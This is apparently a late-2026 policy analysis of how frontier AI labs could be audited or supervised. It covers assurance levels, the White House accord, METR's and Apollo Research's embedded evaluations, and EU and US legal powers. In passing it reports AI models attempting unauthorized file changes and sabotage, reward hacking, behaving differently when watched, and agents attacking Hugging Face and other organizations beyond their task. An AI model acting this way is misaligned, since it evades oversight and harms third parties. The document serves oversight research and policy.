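| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors study one system and take much of what the lab tells them on trust. They could spend three weeks on Larkfield's public chatbot and report, correctly, that they found no evidence it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They might never hear about the internal model that had tried to change files without permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first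 examples.

AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading labs. At this level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the lab's tests, compare its decisions with its written policy, and confirm that the model they are testing is the one in use. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But repeating Larkfield's test would have reproduced the flattering 96 percent, because the flaw was in the choice of cases. Auditors would have found the 74 percent only by inventing new attacks, which AAL-2 also calls for. They could still miss problems in what they didn't sample, or a training run that the lab had deliberately hidden.

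At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the lab does. Auditors follow big decisions as managers make them and account for the lab's computing power, so a large training run would be hard to hide. If the lab makes a major change, its certification automatically weakens until the auditors have reviewed it. Most concealment should fail, but a lab that had tampered with the monitoring equipment might go undetected.

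AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the lab will cheat if it can. Auditors test samples of the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal unreported computing. This level aims to provide the kind of confidence that countries want before they rely on an arms control treaty, and it could be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. A lab could still deceive the auditors with a completely new method.

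Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $5 million audit would add 0.5% to the research spending of a lab that spends $1 billion a year on research. Qualified auditors are much scarcer, and Brundage and colleagues want to train academic researchers to increase their number. They also describe the levels as preliminary sketches, so the table is better evidence of what auditors would need than of what auditors would find.

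### How much the public would see

Auditors would have all this access, but the public would get only a fairly short, standardized summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The lab's board and senior executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The lab could write the public summary itself, as long as the auditor attested that it was fair. Brundage and colleagues don't think openness alone would be enough, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

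The lab would also see the findings before publication, so it could correct factual errors in the draft and fix problems first. If Larkfield rebuilt its monitor in time, a reader of the summary might learn only that its controls were adequate. That would be good for safety, but it's much like what happens when a bank quietly fixes a problem that examiners have raised.

The audits resemble supervisory examination more closely at the higher assurance levels. One option for continuous monitoring is to place auditors inside the lab with at least as much access as an employee. Brundage and colleagues cite the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants as precedents. At AAL-3, a separate oversight body would receive the unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues expect that governments would probably have to take part at AAL-4.

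Confidential supervision and public audits are more alike than their names suggest. Both depend on outsiders reading a lab's secrets, and both keep most of the evidence private. Public audits differ in that the verdict is public, several auditors can do the work, and no auditor can order the lab to stop. If a lab refused access without good reason, auditors with no legal right to it could only assume the worst and publish that conclusion.

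### Who could act on a public verdict

A hospital can't properly test a frontier model before it buys one. If audits were public, thousands of buyers could rely on the same one. Governments could also refuse to buy AI for health or defense from any lab that lacks an audit at a set level.

Public audits would reward careful labs. At present a lab may pay for months of testing while a careless rival makes the same claims for much less. Confidential ratings don't correct this because customers can't see them. If one lab could show customers an AAL-2 audit and its rival could not, the rival would have a commercial reason to catch up.

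Insurers would also benefit. Some have moved to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, because the risks are new and hard to price. Audits would give them information for setting premiums, and they could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Investors could use the same information to avoid labs that cut corners.

A company that had bought an audited model could show in court that it took reasonable care, at a time when nobody has settled what reasonable care with AI means. A victim's lawyers could point to a published warning that a lab had ignored. Legislators could compare the labs' results and decide which voluntary practices to make compulsory.

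These incentives work best for products. Customers can refuse to buy a model, but they have no such power over one that a lab uses only internally. Some labs also have little interest in business customers, and Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example. They expect insurance to help mostly with the everyday risks of using AI and much less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Buyers also have little reason to pay more to protect strangers from a catastrophe.

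Publishing audit results is a weak response to the incident at Larkfield in March, when the danger was an unreleased model that wrote training code. A report published months later might embarrass the lab into doing better next time, but it would not take the model off that work. Brundage and colleagues accept that market pressure may be too weak without binding rules. They discuss a legal duty to undergo audits but don't settle on a design.

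### Why several auditors might be better than one agency

One auditor can check another's work. Suppose each of two auditors has a 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The real benefit would be smaller, because auditors who learned the same methods tend to have the same blind spots. But having several auditors makes it possible to give two of them the same evidence and see whether they agree, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a measure of quality.

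Auditors who work with several labs can also spread good practice among them, and competition gives auditors a reason to develop better tests. But competition also lets labs shop around for the most lenient auditor. Standard contracts and paying auditors from a source other than the lab would make that harder. Brundage and colleagues would require outside payment at AAL-3.

A single agency examining every lab would also be politically vulnerable, because anyone who won over its leaders or cut its budget would weaken oversight of the whole industry at once. The administration's unexplained decisions about Fable and GPT-5.6 make this worry understandable. Private auditors would spread the risk, and a new president couldn't dismiss them all.

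The proposal still has this problem in part, because it includes a central "auditor of auditors" to set standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke the credentials of bad auditors. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the securities regulator, but the Senate dropped that provision. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting an AI version with several sources of funding and a board whose members several governments could appoint. If the central body failed anyway, auditors could still publish, but examiners could not if Congress closed their agency.

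### What the labs have agreed to

The leading labs already let some outsiders test their models, mostly on the labs' terms. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the practice at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Evaluators with greater access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the lab could influence what they tested, when, and what they published. Some labs didn't name their evaluators.

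Labs had shown signs of becoming more open. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs, had issued initial best practices. OpenAI had published excerpts from its agreements with testers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed each other's systems. These steps showed that labs would accept outside testing they arranged themselves, but not that they would accept an auditor with the authority to examine whatever it chose.

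On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that made some of this a common promise. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its main terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. Each also promises to bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to set up an independent board committee that receives the reports.

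The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed to. By December 31, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The accord still has no date for finishing an audit.

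There is also no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters it was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but noted that it left questions open.

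The companies have promised third-party audits but have not promised to publish the results, so it is unclear how much the public will learn. The clause on auditors does not require publication, and the auditors' reports go to the board committee. Of the December commitments, only the roadmap has to be announced. A lab could publish its auditor's conclusions voluntarily, and the first to do so would put pressure on the others.

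Auditors see another gap. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the point is correct. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also asks for rules, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

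### What would they audit against?

AI auditors have no equivalent of the accounting principles that financial auditors use. Brundage and colleagues admit that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI audits are detailed enough, and that existing laws mostly require a lab to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. Critics can therefore fairly ask what a clean audit would mean.

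Auditors can check a lab's claims without an outside standard, so such audits would be useful now, while standards are still developing. For example, if a lab claims that it followed its own release procedure, or that its monitor catches 96 percent of sabotage attempts, auditors can find out whether that's true.

It also rewards vague promises. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A monitor that caught 74 percent of attacks could pass if Larkfield had promised only to watch its internal models for suspicious behavior, but would fail if Larkfield had promised to catch 90 percent. The timetable makes this worse, since the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must finish the minimum standards, which they will write themselves.

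Governments could fix the worst of this problem by setting the highest acceptable level of risk in an area and letting private bodies work out how to stay below it, as in proposals that Brundage and colleagues mention. Someone would still have to choose the level and find a way to measure it, and a supervisor would face the same difficulty.

Some standards do exist for the auditors' own work. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers issues such as conflicts of interest, access and limits on publication. Desai points to a new service that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Readers can use standards like these to judge whether an audit was honest and competent, but the standards don't define how safe a lab ought to be.

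Waiting for perfect standards would be a mistake, because auditors and labs will learn what to measure partly by trying. Writing detailed standards too early could be just as bad. Labs would aim to meet the standards rather than to be safe, and standards bodies typically take years to revise their rules while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues prefer stable goals with methods that auditors can update, and they want auditors to choose their own tests rather than confirm results the lab selected.

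Supervisors have an advantage over auditors because they can act on a judgment without first agreeing on a standard with anyone. An auditor can form the same judgment but has to explain it to the public. Even in finance, many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which is more than auditors promise. With AI, a bare "pass" would be even easier to misread. Until standards settle, auditors should publish what they tested, what they couldn't see and what results they got, although these are the details that labs have most reason to keep confidential.

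## The case for outside evaluators who work inside the labs and publish

A lab that won't publish its most sensitive evidence might still let a few outsiders read it and publish their conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to try this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so even if its rivals did not.

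Two things had convinced him that labs needed to slow down. Since about the summer, AI had been greatly speeding up the work of building the next AI. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

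A promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. The evaluators Amodei proposed would verify that a lab keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. As a precedent, he cited the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. Unlike his evaluators, who would be private, those supervisors are officials with legal powers. He did ask governments to require other labs to match Anthropic's commitment.

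Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both welcomed the plan. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Embedded evaluators could still be useful, but his suspicion is a good reason to read the terms on which each lab let them in.

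### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that outside testing needs embedded evaluators to be meaningful, because outsiders who see only the finished model miss risks that arise while the lab is training it or using it internally. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions the group wants to answer: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal the subversion.

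Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows why the training records matter. Labs often train a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding it when a grader, usually another program, approves. The researchers found that as this training went on, models could increasingly favor what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for, and that models behave differently when they're aware of being tested or overseen. A finished model might therefore pass a safety test because it's safe, or because it has learned what graders reward and recognizes the test. An evaluator who can compare saved versions from different stages of training, and see what the lab rewarded at each stage, has a much better chance of telling which explanation is right.

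The argument is even simpler for internal use. Nobody who tested only Larkfield's public products would have come across its troublesome internal model.

A bank-style examiner or an auditor with enough access could study the same training records and internal logs. The embedded evaluators' main advantage in 2026 was that labs had already let them in, without waiting for a statute or agreed audit standards.

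### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, was the first group to get this kind of access. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

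Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Its stated aim was to close the gap between what the company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools, with about as much access as its own risk-assessment teams have. Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look “Under the Hood”* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend). It doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according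 to ITHome's *Anthropic Opens Employee-Like Access to Outside AI Overseers* (2026), a Chinese report.

METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can still redact information, but only in narrow categories that it must define in advance. Sizov gives customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they're justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

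These are generous terms for a voluntary arrangement, but ITHome reports that critics saw possible conflicts of interest, pointed to failures in the auditing industry and called for stronger government regulation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests soon became harder to provide than expertise.

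### What METR found from documents alone

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, before it began working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development, but thought the report's evidence for this was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

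A second review, on October 20, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to the review before the new arrangement, so Anthropic could still veto publication and redact any part, but it made no redactions. After feedback from the company, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

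Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

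The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders with only the public report would have overestimated this safeguard and had no way of knowing it. The reviewers' access was therefore valuable, even though the public still can't read the examples.

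The finding is also worrying for the future. A lab whose models are safe mainly because they're weak becomes less safe each time it improves them. METR's next assessment looked at how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

### Eleven weeks on the speed of research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the best test so far of what embedded evaluators can do. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters because a lab whose models help build better models could move faster than anyone, including its own safety staff, can check its work.

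METR's study of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no money but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

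METR worked almost entirely from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Even so, METR got more access than it expected. One of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which let METR place models that were never released to the public on the same timeline as those that were.

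Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, say, it was now rising by about 19. The 95 percent confidence interval around that ratio of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis matter more:

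- Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.
- If the index includes other developers' models, the ratio falls to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.
- Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

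On the other side, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. This is something that only an insider could have checked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.)

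METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace had doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The interviews give some idea of how this happens. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

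Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't judge this for themselves because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic took out

That was one of many redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from learning confidential information that might speed them up. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

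For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right was much broader than the redaction categories it had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because METR had started work two months before the announcement. It isn't clear that the new terms would have kept much of the evidence from being redacted. Architecture is one of the protected categories, and Anthropic had already described computing and training data as commercially sensitive. The next big METR assessment will show how narrow the categories are in practice.

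The public evidence fits anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR judged that the pace had about doubled, based partly on evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen. Brinsa reports that METR conceded readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". An outside statistician can rerun the benchmark analysis with different assumptions, but can't judge whether the unpublished evidence should settle which assumptions to use.

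Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the evidence shows which methods speed up research most, publishing it would help every other lab go faster, which Amodei says he wants to avoid. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. The same redactions would protect both the public from a faster race and Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't tell which motive decided a given case.

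Both motives are reasons to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions if the report couldn't have been published without them, but thinks Congress should want the full version and endorses a call to subpoena Anthropic. A bank examiner's agency would already have the file without needing a subpoena.

The public still learned things from this access that it couldn't have learned otherwise. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa writes that the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

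So the public sentence was accurate, and an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have passed it. But a reader could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator who understands what a number is for can catch this kind of problem, but it is hard to write an audit standard that covers it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months later. At twice the old pace of progress, that delay is long enough for advances that used to take more than seven months.

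METR's staff also seem to have moved toward the more alarming answer after eleven weeks among a lab's employees. Mowshowitz had expected a result like this and was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected it too. The evaluators don't look captured in this case, but one assessment can't show how they would behave after several years.

### The pilots at OpenAI

On September 12, Altman responded to Amodei's essay by pledging that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee level" access. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

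OpenAI made agreements with its first embedded assessors in November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined job.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, they get selected models, including unreleased ones, along with versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

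METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the kind of training in which a grader rewards the model's attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task).

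Goodfire will analyze the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does less to help outsiders check the company. Goodfire does also plan to publish what it learns.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the deal.

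The rule about interviews is stricter. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend during a training run. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule should prevent some false reports based on one person's faulty memory. But evaluators most need a witness when logs are missing, and in those cases the rule lets the company decide whether they can publish the witness's account.

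Mowshowitz argues that these arrangements are welcome but don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. But OpenAI offers evaluators access to only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, which is much less than an employee has. OpenAI also presented the pilots as a way of meeting the White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz takes that as a sign that the company is retreating from the stronger promise, though he hopes the pilots will lead to it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many other researchers also say the program falls far short of what the company promised.

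The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. How much the gap matters depends on what evaluators are looking for. Deep access to one large training run may be enough to tell whether it produced a model that misbehaves. But an evaluator confined to that run can't discover problems elsewhere, and OpenAI agreed to the choice of run in advance. METR would not see a careless team working on a smaller model.

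The comparison with Anthropic is also closer than it looks from the two announcements. METR's big assessment at Anthropic covered a single topic and relied on data that Anthropic agreed to supply, and Anthropic then redacted most of the best evidence. About nine of the assessment's eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Anthropic has made the stronger promise, but METR has not yet published an assessment done entirely under it.

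### Half auditor, half examiner

Amodei compared his evaluators with bank supervisors, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. Four features distinguish a bank examiner from a company's auditor, and the comparison holds for only some of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI | Which rival model it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays | Anthropic chose METR and doesn't pay it | OpenAI chose the four groups | Audit |
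| Is access a legal right? | No, Anthropic grants it | No, OpenAI grants it for agreed topics | Audit |
| Is presence continuous? | Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | Supervision at Anthropic, audit at OpenAI |
| Who sees the results | The public sees conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | The public sees reports; OpenAI can request redactions | Public audit |

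METR depends less on Anthropic than an auditor does on the company that hires it, because METR has no fee to lose. It could still lose its access, since no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a harsh report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner.

The bank comparison works best for continuous presence. A METR team at Larkfield in March could have read the alerts about the internal model on the day they appeared and asked the engineer on call what had happened. If Larkfield's managers had been willing to listen, a conversation that afternoon might have done more good than a report published in the summer.

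The arrangement in the last row is weaker than it looks, because although METR's reports are public, most of the evidence that mattered in November stayed as secret as a bank's examination file. Bank regulators can at least issue an order based on what they read in the file, but the people who read the secret evidence at Anthropic had no power to order anything, and the arrangement didn't pass that evidence to anyone who did.

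Amodei now wants legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes five principles for it. One is embedded evaluators, separate from testing and auditing. If a statute gave evaluators a right of access, a lab could no longer end an awkward arrangement at will, and the second row of the table would move to supervision. The first row would move too if someone other than the lab chose the evaluators. Another principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Judging by METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, anyone enforcing that limit would need the evidence that the company redacted.

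## Who can make a lab show what it knows

A bank can't redact the documents its examiners read. Federal law lets the OCC's examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. A bank can also give them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. This matters after an accident, because lawyers often run the inquiry and their papers may contain the best account of what went wrong. Supporters of supervision have powers like these in mind when they argue that a supervisor would learn more about an AI lab than an auditor could.

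They are right about the powers, but no supervisor has yet used anything like them inside a frontier lab. As of December 2026, the outsiders who have seen the most are private evaluators the labs invited.

### What outsiders can reach today

How much a legal right to evidence would add depends on the kind of evidence. Outsiders can already test finished models, but it's much harder for them to get records of why a model turned out as it did, what it has done inside the company, and who decided to accept the risk.

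| Evidence | By law | By contract | By public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models | EU officials can evaluate models on the EU market | Yes; labs let private groups and government institutes test them | Yes; anyone can try a released model, and labs publish their own results |
| Versions saved during training | Doubtful before release, even in the EU | Some, in Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | No |
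| Logs of internal use | California gets summaries of the lab's own risk assessments | METR at Anthropic; selected records at OpenAI | Only what the lab lets out |
| Safety incidents | California and the EU require reports of the worst; state prosecutors can subpoena records | Sometimes, within limits the lab sets | When the lab or a victim discloses one, or an outsider finds it |
| Staff messages and testimony | Mostly by subpoena, after something has gone wrong | Interviews, if staff feel free to talk | Leaks and court cases |
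| Board papers | Mostly by subpoena, after something has gone wrong | No announced agreement promises them | Almost never |

Board papers are a serious gap because they would show what directors knew when they accepted a risk. But even an examiner can only read what someone wrote down. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs record every consequential decision before acting on it, with the evidence, the name of the person who decided and any challenge they received. This would include decisions made well before a release, such as which incidents to class as minor. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary.

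### The powers that exist

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can require documents and information. If those don't settle whether a developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or sends misleading answers up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

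On paper, this is close to what a bank examiner has. The main difference is that the Act puts nobody inside the lab, so officials need to know enough from outside to ask for the right documents.

The first test came from incidents in the summer. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organizations during testing. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

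*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing a Bloomberg story, that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is still assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defense, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that a developer does before putting a model on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might answer that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument has some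 basis, since the developer of a powerful model already on the market has a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks, and a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the Hugging Face attack. But if the labs win, Europe's powers will not cover training runs and unreleased models, which an examiner would most want to inspect.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a reporting law. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general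 can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect a lab. Its definition of an incident is also narrow, and most of the categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The category closest to the OpenAI case covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could dispute every part of this definition.

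New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, to assess large developers and publish an annual report. Because the office's staff will work alongside bank examiners, bank-style examination of AI labs may be more likely to start in New York than anywhere else in the country. However, the law doesn't provide for resident teams, and the office will begin with what the labs send it.

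The best-known government testers have no legal power to make a lab cooperate. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Both employ public officials and see secret information, as supervisors do, but their legal position is closer to METR's, because a lab that stopped cooperating would break no law.

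State prosecutors can go further into a company's files than any of these bodies. A subpoena can reach emails, logs and board papers. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fifteen state attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve evidence, including notes that its agents had left for future versions of themselves, as The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports. But prosecutors usually investigate after the harm, looking for broken laws, and they have no routine for coming back soon afterward to check the fixes.

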